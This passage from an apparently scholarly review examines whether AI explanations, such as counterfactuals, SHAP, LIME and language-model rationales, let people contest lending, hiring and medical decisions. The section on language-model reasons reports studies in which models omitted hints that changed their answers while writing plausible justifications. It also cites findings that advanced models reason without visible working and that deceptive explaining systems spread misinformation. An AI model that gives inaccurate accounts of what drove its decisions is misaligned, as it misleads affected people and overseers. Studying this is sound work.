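Counterfactual explanations seem to avoid this problem because they describe what the model would do. In Wachter and colleagues' example, the lender would have approved the applicant's loan if their income had been £45,000. If someone has run the model with that income and it approved the loan, the statement is true. But the applicant may still be unable to conclude anything about an income of £46,000.

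*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a person can learn from such an explanation. A refused loan applicant, for example, starts with some idea of what kind of model the lender uses. The refusal rules out every model of that kind that would have approved the application. The explanation counts as informative if it rules out some further way the model could have treated other people.

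If a decision tree can be any size, a SHAP explanation or an ordinary counterfactual is compatible with any decisions about a finite list of other people. For example, a large enough tree can make a tiny exception around £45,000, approving that income but refusing £44,000 and £46,000. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the tree can make an exception for each one. Ordinary counterfactuals are equally uninformative about smooth functions if there is no limit on how fast the functions can change direction.

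Explanations become informative if the model's complexity is limited. For example, a decision tree with at most three yes-or-no questions per applicant can have at most eight different outcomes. The tree must also fit the explanation, which leaves fewer possible decisions for other applicants. Explanations are also informative if the applicant knows that the output can't change too abruptly. Even for a complicated model, a counterfactual is informative if it is the closest one, because the applicant then knows that any smaller change would still have led to a refusal. But the software people use in practice searches for a close counterfactual and can't guarantee that it is the closest.

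These results show that a faithful explanation can still be useless for planning, but not that explanations in use usually are. The theorems require the reader to rule things out with certainty, while most people would be satisfied with a good chance of being right. Günther and colleagues leave that weaker standard for later work and accept that explanations can help developers find bugs. Their proofs cover only data in tables. Real credit models are also limited in size. The applicant doesn't know those limits, but the lender could disclose them.

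All of this assumes that the lender is honest. Researchers have also shown that organisations can make explanations that hide what a model uses.

### Explanation cards

Several of the same researchers have since proposed that every explanation come with a card stating how far the explanation holds and what the reader may conclude from it (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). A lender could add such a card to the explanations it gives.

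They imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who learns that she would have got a loan if she'd had $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years. She assumes that having more than $14,000 would also be enough, and that being two years older and earning slightly more won't change the result. With a complicated model, either assumption may be false.

One sample card is for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, larger savings would also be enough, provided that the applicant doesn't open a current account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. Without the card, an applicant could save the money, also open a current account, and be refused again without understanding why.

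Another card is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22, and the values for similar patients rise with age. The doctor might infer that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. In one case the researchers tested, the predicted risk fell when they raised the patient's age and changed nothing else. Raising the age had also changed the SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. The card therefore shows the range of effects that a change in age has on the model's output for similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor knows not to use the SHAP values to infer how a change in age would affect the prediction.

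A card changes who is responsible for misreadings. At present, the applicant is expected to know what a counterfactual does and doesn't imply. A lender that issues a card has to work this out and put it in writing, and a regulator could then check the statement against the model. But a card can't make an unreliable explanation reliable, and sometimes its main use is to show that an explanation holds only for tiny changes. The lender also still chooses what to explain, so the conflict of interest that Bordt and colleagues described remains. It would take experiments with people to find out whether applicants would understand the cards.

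### Reasons written by language models

No formula connects a language model's explanation of its own decision to the inputs, so researchers usually test such explanations by changing something in the input. Suppose a model compares two job candidates and picks the first, but switches to the second when someone adds a note that the manager likes the second. The test has to be repeated, because a language model can change its answer even when the input stays the same. If the model reliably switches when the note is added, the note must have influenced it. If its stated reasons then mention only the second candidate's experience, they leave out something that made a difference.

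Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. On one set of tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. On questions about people, the models gave answers that matched stereotypes and justified them on other grounds. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are now long out of date.

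Later models write out their working before they answer, but this working can leave out what changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

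A model that omits the hint may still mention several real influences, so these rates don't mean that only 25% or 39% of the models' explanations were faithful. The test can find only the influences that researchers think to add. But such an omission could be serious in hiring or lending, where the missing influence might be a candidate's age or a manager's preference.

A model's written reasoning may also be becoming less useful as evidence of how it reached an answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the text that accompanies its answer doesn't necessarily show how it got there.

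### Changing the stated reason

Researchers can also remove the reason a model gives for rejecting someone and see whether the decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this for systems that decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model rewrote the records of rejected patients so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and another model checked the changes. The researchers then ran the eligibility systems again on the edited records.

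Depending on the system, the decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A patient could therefore deal with every problem on the list and still get the same decision. When one system's instructions explicitly asked for everything that would have to change, its rate rose only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. A clinician who checked a sample of the rewritten records found about 80% of the changes valid. If invalid changes never altered a decision, even a perfectly faithful system would have scored only about 80%. The stated reasons may also have been true but incomplete. A trial might exclude a patient for both kidney disease and a recent operation, and a system that mentions only the kidney disease will still reject the patient after it is removed from the record. The applicant at the second lender, who had to fix two things, faced the same problem.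 An incomplete list of reasons is less misleading than an invented one, but it doesn't help the patient decide what to do next any better.

The same paper describes an alternative called VERDICT, which resembles Leonelli's proposal for welfare claims. Language models translate the trial's requirements and the patient's record into precise conditions. A solver, the kind of program Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used to check letters about food assistance, then makes the decision. It also works out the smallest set of changes that would reverse it. The reasons are faithful to the translated record because the decision and the reasons come from the same calculation. On two sets of test cases, VERDICT agreed better with the reference answers than the other systems, so giving faithful reasons didn't reduce accuracy here.

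The translation can still be wrong. In one set of 363 cases, VERDICT's answers differed from the reference answers 59 times. Ten of these differences came from misreading the text, and 31 from treating missing information differently. As in Leonelli's design, the people affected could at least see a misread fact and correct it. The test records were artificial and tidier than real hospital notes.

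Language models' reasons also depend on what companies have trained and instructed the models to write. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, gave models dilemmas such as whether an AI assistant in a personnel department should reveal that an unqualified candidate got a job through favouritism. They compared an ordinary LLaMA model with versions they had trained further on examples of following or breaking social norms. They classified 20 answers for each combination of model and instructions.

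Without special instructions, the ordinary model cited rules in eight of its 20 answers and moral principles in another eight. The version trained to break norms cited self-interest, such as protecting someone's reputation, in 17. When instructions stressed honesty and fairness, every version cited moral principles in all 20 answers. Opposite instructions made the ordinary model cite self-interest in 17. Of the two other models, Qwen resisted the extra training better, while Pixtral often gave incoherent answers.

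This study shows that a deployer can change the kind of reasons a model gives with a short instruction that the person the decision is about never sees. If a lender told its model to write in terms of affordability, a letter about affordability would be weak evidence of what led to the refusal. The study doesn't test whether the reasons a model gives are faithful to what produced its decision. The training and the instructions often changed the models' choices as well as their reasons, so the new reasons may have matched the new choices.

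Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues defend the use of such reasons as evidence anyway. They point out that in Bovens's definition of accountability, the forum judges the account an actor gives and cannot observe the actor's thoughts. That defence works if the lender adopts the model's text as its own account, because a court or regulator can then question the lender about it. It is less convincing if the lender presents the text as the model's reasons and declines to vouch for them.

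### When explanations are faithful

Some explanations are exactly right. A points table adds up a separate contribution from each input. SHAP recovers these contributions, so the applicant can see how much each input added compared with the average. Rudin could reply that a lender with a points table doesn't need SHAP, because it can publish the table.

A complicated model may behave like a points table for applicants who resemble each other. Günther, Szabados and colleagues show how to check this. Among people similar to the applicant, the lender measures how much each input's SHAP value varies between those with the same value for that input. If this variance is at most ε for each of d inputs, a sum of separate contributions can reproduce the model in that group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With four inputs and a variance of 0.0001, the limit is 16 × 0.0001 = 0.0016, or a typical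 error of at most 0.04 on an approval score between 0 and 1. The lender could state this figure alongside the explanation. An error of 0.04 hardly matters to an applicant far below the cutoff, but it could reverse the result for someone just under it.

Language models' explanations can also be faithful enough to be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that they help to predict the models' behaviour. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because an explanation can mention most of what influences a model, and so help to predict its answers, while leaving out one hint. A recruiter could reasonably use such explanations to learn roughly what a model looks for, but they can't be relied on to show whether it marks down older candidates, because age may be the influence they omit.

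The investigator would do better to change the ages and run the model again. The lender could test the refused loan the same way, keeping the applicant's income, debt and employment fixed, raising the credit score from 580 in steps of ten, and recording the decision each time. If the model approves the loan at 640 and at every higher score, the lender can truthfully tell the applicant that a score of 640 would have been enough. It could then vary the other inputs to see whether a smaller change in one of them would also have led to approval. An auditor with the saved model version could repeat the test.

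## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

A lender's letter can describe a refusal accurately without giving the applicant any reason to think the refusal was a mistake. But an applicant who wants to blame someone for a wrongful refusal has to show that the lender should have approved the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues set out why the usual explanations don't show this and identify the three kinds of evidence that can.

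### What makes a refusal wrong

Suppose a lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't see the future, so it approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.80. Its model gives one applicant 0.74, and the lender refuses. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the decision the lender made from two decisions it could have aimed at:

- **The decision the facts warrant** is to approve the applicant if they would in fact repay.
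- **The decision the features warrant** is to approve if p(x) > 0.80, where x is the applicant's true income, debts and so on, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays.
- **The decision made** is to approve if p̂(x̃) > 0.80, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the file contains.

A lender can refuse people who would have repaid even when it estimates their probability of repayment correctly and follows its own threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the true probability for people like this applicant is 0.74. About 74 of every 100 such people would repay, but the lender refuses all 100. The lender accepted those mistakes when it chose 0.80, so an applicant who objects to them is objecting to the threshold.

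An applicant who suspects an error might be able to establish any of four things, which Freiesleben and colleagues arrange from weakest to strongest:

1. The model's estimate is inaccurate for someone with similar features.
2. The decision is wrong for someone with similar features, given the threshold.
3. The decision is wrong for this applicant, given their true features and the threshold.
4. The decision is wrong for this applicant, given whether they would repay.

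Only the last two are grounds for overturning the refusal. If the file is correct, an error about this applicant at the third level implies errors at the first two levels, because the applicant counts as similar to themselves. Errors at the first two levels don't imply one at the third, and most models are inaccurate about somebody.

### Explanations that conflict with common sense

The applicant asked for $20,000, and a LIME explanation implies that asking for more would have helped. This looks absurd, since larger loans are normally harder to repay. Suppose the applicant is right that this loan would be too. The table gives the model's estimates and two possible sets of true values.

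| Loan requested | Model's estimate | Truth, version A | Truth, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| $20,000 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| $21,000 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

In both versions, the true probability falls as the loan grows while the model's estimate rises, so the model must be wrong somewhere. In version A, the model is exactly right about this applicant, and all three refusals are correct. In version B, the lender should have approved all three loans. LIME's explanation depends only on the model, so it is the same in both versions and can't show which one is true.

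Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general result by contradiction. If the model were right about everyone near the applicant, its estimates would never rise with the size of the loan. Of all such models, a flat one would be closest to LIME's rising line. So if LIME's line is closer to the actual model than to a flat one, the actual model is wrong about someone near the applicant. In the example, the line rises by 0.02 per $1,000, and its mean squared distance from a flat line is (0.02² + 0² + 0.02²)/3, or about 0.00027. To use this result, the applicant would need to know that LIME's mean squared error was below 0.00027, but a refusal letter is unlikely to include that error.

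Counterfactual explanations can conflict with another intuition, that people who are almost identical should get the same decision. On data about 1,000 German borrowers, Freiesleben and colleagues found a decision tree that refused someone who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same answer, the tree is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. A lender could also reject the intuition, because any threshold separates some people who are almost identical. The tree was also less accurate on the test cases than approving everyone would have been (68% against 70%), so the example doesn't show that such conflicts are common in the models lenders use.

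The third method they examine is Anchors, from the inventors of LIME, which looks for a rule that nearly always produces the same decision for similar people. Suppose the lender refuses 98% of similar applicants who want more than 30 months to repay, and the applicant believes that large savings justify any loan. If more than 2% of these applicants have large savings, the lender must have refused some of them, and those refusals were wrong if the belief is correct. If the applicant doesn't have large savings, this again shows only that there are errors among similar applicants. If they do, their own refusal was wrong, but they could have worked that out from their savings without the Anchor.

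### When equally good models disagree

A developer who retrains a model with different random numbers can get one that is just as accurate but reaches different decisions about some people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues think it gives a rejected loan applicant a real argument against the decision, because the lender may have no better reason to trust the model that refused the loan than one that would have approved it.

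Suppose the developer trains 100 equally good models, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. If the applicant's features warrant approval, 60 models are wrong, and if they warrant refusal, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the shares of models that refuse and approve.

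That figure describes the lender's way of choosing a model, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. If refusal is the right answer, all 60 models that refused are right. The figure also doesn't depend on whether the lender's model was in the majority. A split of 90 to 10 gives a minimum of 10% either way, but an applicant has a much better complaint if the model that refused them was one of the 10. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) is more cautious, and says that an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have approved may have grounds to question the decision.

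The number of people this affects varies. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to predict reoffending. They built 78 simple scoring models of similar accuracy and tested them on people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, and most of the rest were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo had required the models to have similar error rates for different groups and never to raise someone's risk score for making progress in prison, which they suggest may be why they found less disagreement than earlier studies of other data.

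They propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the models, as a "built-in appeal" that nobody has to request. Compared with using a single model, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as risky from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. A lender with the same policy would approve anyone approved by at least one model, and would bear the cost of the extra defaults.

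*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes telling the deployer how divided the models are about each person. Its "conflict ratio" is the smaller of the two shares, so it is 0.40 for the applicant above, and the paper proposes that a person review cases where it is high. A few hundred models can be enough to estimate the ratio if the developer varies both the training data and the settings. On data about US defendants, 500 models disagreed about 48% of people, compared with 52% for the more than two million decision trees found by an exhaustive search. A ratio of zero is weak evidence that the decision is safe, because a larger set might include a model that disagrees. The ratio also depends on which models count as equally good. In an experiment on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues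 included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, and a lender could reasonably say that such a model is worse.

The most important reply is that lenders can resolve the disagreement. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how to use two conflicting models to improve at least one of them. Suppose one model predicts that 84% of a group of 1,000 borrowers will repay, and another, equally accurate overall, predicts 74%. If 750 repay, the first model's predictions were 0.09 too high on average. Lowering each of them by 0.09 reduces the model's mean squared error for the group by 0.09², or 0.0081. The developer then repeats the process with another large group on which the models disagree. Roth and colleagues prove that this soon produces two models that agree about almost everyone. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity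 in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) tested the method on five datasets, including the German credit data, and the models' predictions became almost identical.

An applicant who finds a conflicting model therefore has a good reason to demand that the lender reconcile the two, but both models may then refuse the loan. Roth and colleagues stress that their method guarantees that the models will agree, but not that they will be correct. The method also requires outcome data for the people in each disputed group, which lenders don't have for the applicants they refused. The corrected model may also no longer be a simple points table.

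The models will still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest giving these people the benefit of the doubt or sending their cases to experts, which is practical if there are not many of them. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, found that a similar approach, combining several models and making no prediction when they disagreed too much, reduced the number of arbitrary results and improved accuracy.

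### Wrong facts and missing facts

The second kind of evidence is a mistake in the file. Suppose the applicant with the estimate of 0.74 can prove that one of the listed debts belongs to someone else, and without that debt the model's estimate rises to 0.83. By the lender's own model and threshold, the applicant should now be approved. To defend the refusal, the lender would have to argue that its model is unreliable. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to be able to see the data the lender used and run the model on corrected values.

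This argument assumes that the model is right, whereas the argument from disagreeing models assumes that the file is right and the model may be wrong. An applicant who first used the LIME explanation to show that the model is inaccurate nearby would also give the lender a reason to doubt the 0.83, so the applicant would do better to start with the debt.

An applicant can also accept the model and the file but point to a fact that neither includes. Suppose the applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job, and 88% of otherwise similar people with such a contract repay, but the application form didn't ask about future jobs. The refusal was right given the recorded features but wrong given all the evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence, and rely on the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on everything they know.

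According to a theorem used to support this claim, ideal predictions that use more evidence lead to no more mistakes on average. If every mistake counts equally, this is true for a threshold of 0.50 but can fail for 0.80. For example, if 100 applicants each have a 0.82 probability of repaying, a lender using the 0.80 threshold approves them all, and 18 default. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a probability of 0.78 and 50 with 0.86. The lender now refuses the first 50, of whom 39 would have repaid, and approves the others, of whom 7 default. The number of mistakes rises from 18 to 46.

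But a threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good customer. With that weighting, the extra evidence reduces the cost of the mistakes from 72 (18 × 4) to 67 (39 + 7 × 4). The theorem therefore holds if the lender counts each mistake at the cost its threshold implies. But the theorem is about averages, and some people in the example lost their loans because of the extra evidence. Applicants will mostly send in facts that help them, so a lender may be right to give those facts less weight than if it had collected them from everyone.

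Lenders also rarely have a model that calculates how much a new fact should change the estimate, so the applicant has to argue for the change. A student accused of cheating on an essay has an easier task, because earlier drafts can help show what the student did, whereas nobody can yet check whether the applicant will repay.

### Getting a case reopened

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote, sets a lower standard. They distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and require only the second. An explanation then has to show a serious possibility of error. By this standard, the tree that would have approved a loan of 1,382 but not 1,344 might justify a review, although it can't show that the refusal was wrong. Much of the apparent disagreement between the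 two papers comes from this difference in standards.

Huang and Grote consider three kinds of failure. The first is discrimination. A counterfactual showing that changing only an applicant's race would have led to a job interview may be enough to demand that the employer revoke the rejection. Employers turned Kyle Behm down because of his personality tests. Even if a better test score would have got him an interview, he would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered the score and that it was irrelevant to the job.

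The employer usually supplies the counterfactual with the smallest change, which may not be the relevant one. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, who would have got the job with one more year of experience, but would also have got it if he had been white. They think he should be able to rely on the second fact even if the software counts it as a larger change. Combinations of changes matter too, because a model might reject a white woman and a Black man but accept a white man with the same qualifications. If each of ten protected characteristics could change in only one way, there would be 1,023 combinations to check.

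In the second kind of failure, a model that is accurate overall relies on a pattern that doesn't fit a particular person. Yaojun, another invented character, learns that a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much of it. He can use the counterfactual to identify which part of his medical history to raise, if he knows enough medicine to see the connection. But thalassaemia can also cause anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction could still be correct for another reason. Yaojun has shown that the model's pattern doesn't fit him, which justifies a review, but a doctor would have to work out his risk.

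The third kind of error is clerical. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She will notice the mistake only if the explanation happens to include the debt-to-income ratio below which she would have been approved, and she knows that hers is already lower. Huang and Grote agree with Freiesleben and colleagues that it is simpler to show her the file.

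To make counterfactuals more useful, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own. The loan applicant could ask what the model would have decided without the stranger's debt, and then ask about a different postcode or age. Because applicants would choose the questions, the lender could not reveal only the counterfactuals that suit it. The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote therefore adopt Vredenburgh's proposal of expert helpers, who would advise people on what to ask, much as a doctor helps a patient work out which habits might be causing a headache. They accept that this would be expensive, and that well-off people might be best at using the answers to game the system.

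### Whose standards, and whose fault

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a lender by its own standards. They think this is practical, because most disputes never reach a court and a lender should listen to evidence that it has broken its own rules. But a lender could then require a 0.99 probability of repayment, refuse someone whose true probability was 0.97, and count as having decided correctly. A model that made accurate predictions from applicants' race would also pass. Freiesleben and colleagues say that people can challenge such decisions on ethical grounds, which their framework leaves out. Huang and Grote let the law and other rules determine which inputs are unacceptable, but they too set aside whether the lender should use the model at all, and they assume that someone has already established its general accuracy.

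The two papers differ on whether the lender wants to find its mistakes. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the lender as sharing the applicant's interest in a correct decision, since it loses a good customer when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Huang and Grote expect the lender to resist finding mistakes, because admitting one can damage its reputation or expose it to a claim.

Both also treat the model's output as the decision, but when an employee decides, a flaw in the model may have made no difference. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models gave 73.2% of the applicants different scores from one to ten, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. Showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of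 admission by 0.42 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The experiment can't rule out an effect of about one point, which would matter because only about 4% of these applicants got in. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university had no cutoff based on the score. An employee with little time and only the model's output might follow it much more closely.

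If a refusal turns out to be wrong, neither paper's framework determines who was at fault. The bureau or the lender may have been careless about the stranger's debt, or neither may have been. A split of 60 to 40 between models can arise even if the developer did everything properly, but a lender that knew about the split and refused the applicant without a second look can be asked to defend that choice. The lender can't be blamed for overlooking a job contract it had no reason to ask about, but it can be blamed for ignoring the contract once the applicant has sent it in. By then the house may have been sold to someone else, and reversing the refusal would not compensate the applicant for losing it.

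## How explanations change trust, blame and appeals

A wrongful refusal usually stands unless somebody challenges it. Explanations are supposed to help people do that, but they could also persuade people to accept decisions they should contest. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

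*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of November 2026, reports that two kinds of explanation made people less inclined to appeal. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation. Cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, rose from 2.82 to 4.22. Affective trust, the emotional kind, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers think explanations build trust mainly by making people feel that the court respects them, a feeling that accounted for 61% to 72% of the effect.

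Fewer appeals would be welcome if the explanations put off only people with no case, but more mistakes would stand if they also put off people whose rulings were wrong. The release doesn't mention varying whether the ruling was correct or the explanation true, so it is unclear from its figures which happened. The two explanations had almost the same effect on appeals, although only one was about the ruling itself, which suggests that getting an explanation mattered more than its content. The participants had nothing at stake, and on average they still leaned towards appealing.

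Evidence from real courts is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research on AI in the justice system, found that evaluations often measure efficiency and task performance but neglect fairness, comprehension and the legitimacy of the procedure.

### Reasons with no content

Some experiments use placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but no real content. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested one on 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a place at a nearby bilingual daycare, and a graduate applying for a master's course. They then saw the authority's decision, made by either an official or an automated system, and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

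One version of the daycare letter told the mother only that there was no place for her child. A second added that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", a statement that would fit any decision. A third gave the general rule that allocation depends on the capacity of the chosen centres. A fourth gave the rule and the cause, that the chosen centres were full. A fifth gave the rule and a counterfactual, that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the fairness rating across the three cases, compared with giving no reason.

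| Reason in the letter | Official's decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Rule and counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Rule and cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

For automated decisions, the empty reason had about a quarter of the effect of the specific cause, so people responded to content. But when an official decided the university application, the empty reason had about the same effect as the specific ones. Specific reasons also reduced the fairness advantage of human decisions over automated ones from at least 0.47 points to about 0.2.

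Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves, and no real system had made the decisions. Participants couldn't check whether a reason was true, so a false one with the same wording would have received the same rating. The experiment didn't measure appeals, but it shows that a lender could make a refusal seem fairer by giving a specific reason, whether or not it was the real reason.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises other experiments with empty explanations, which had mixed results. In one, empty explanations raised trust in software that recommends healthy choices as much as real ones did. In another, they made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. In a third, they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. Trust is a poor guide to whether an explanation has real content, but such content did help people learn in an experiment with chess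 puzzles that the paper also describes. People did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones.

People are harder to mislead when they can see a system's mistakes. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time, each with faithful explanations, unfaithful ones or none. Neither kind of explanation raised the trust participants reported. Unfaithful explanations lowered trust in the middle classifier, and participants distrusted the worst one whatever the explanation. Participants also labelled the items themselves, so they could compare the system's answers with their own, which a loan applicant can't do. False explanations can also persuade people. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive systems that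 explain their answers can strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians notice when an explanation reveals a fault in an AI model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and test results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it, and the model was systematically biased for three of those six. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the model's predictions.

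In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe biased models, one of which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray a model had relied on. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The explanations seemed to recover about two points of the loss, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left accuracy with the biased model about four points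 lower than without AI.

This is a problem for Baum and colleagues' hope that an explanation will let someone like Herbert recognise discrimination. The heatmaps pointed to the fault, but a clinician who saw highlighted bones had to work out that the model was treating bone density as a sign of age. Jabbour said that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A plain sentence such as "This prediction is based mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better, but the experiment tested only heatmaps. It also used written cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

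If heatmaps make no clear difference to hundreds of clinicians, a hospital that blames one doctor for a missed diagnosis needs more evidence than a heatmap on the screen to show that the doctor should have noticed the AI's bias.

Later work partly confirms these findings. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance when they use AI. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. Two studies in that review found that clinicians trusted the AI less after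 seeing explanations of incorrect advice, which is the effect defenders of explanations hope for.

### Following right and wrong advice

Explanations can improve average accuracy without making anyone better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations make people five percentage points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. They will follow right advice in four more cases and wrong advice in one more, so they will decide correctly in three more cases overall. But the person affected by the extra wrong decision is worse off because of the explanation.

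*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice. Written explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate recommendations for different kinds of data. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

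*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a much larger effect among 46 physicians. Using a language model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong answer 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% with one.

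The answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, such as how convincing they sounded, so the citations may not account for the whole effect. A citation also gives only a justifying reason, and a physician who finds it persuasive may stop looking for a mistake.

Expertise can help protect people from being misled by explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions. When a language model supplied explanations, lay people became more inclined to accept the AI's output uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Applicants and claimants are usually closer to the lay people in expertise.

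Some results are more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study that deliberately gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved their overall performance, but the measure combined accepting correct advice with rejecting incorrect advice, so the whole gain could have come from accepting correct advice more often. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* found that people who had misread a radiology report sometimes changed to the right answer after seeing why the AI had made a wrong prediction. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider their own reasoning.

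### Whom people blame

Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that people may blame software more if it explains its decisions, and that this could draw blame away from the people behind it. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested how explanations affect blame in three experiments with 209, 406 and 538 US adults.

In the first, a company called Systemy used an AI system to choose software developers, and the system rejected an applicant called Taylor. Participants read that the system gave no explanation, that it rejected Taylor for lack of experience, or that it rejected her because she was a woman. They then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and Systemy deserved.

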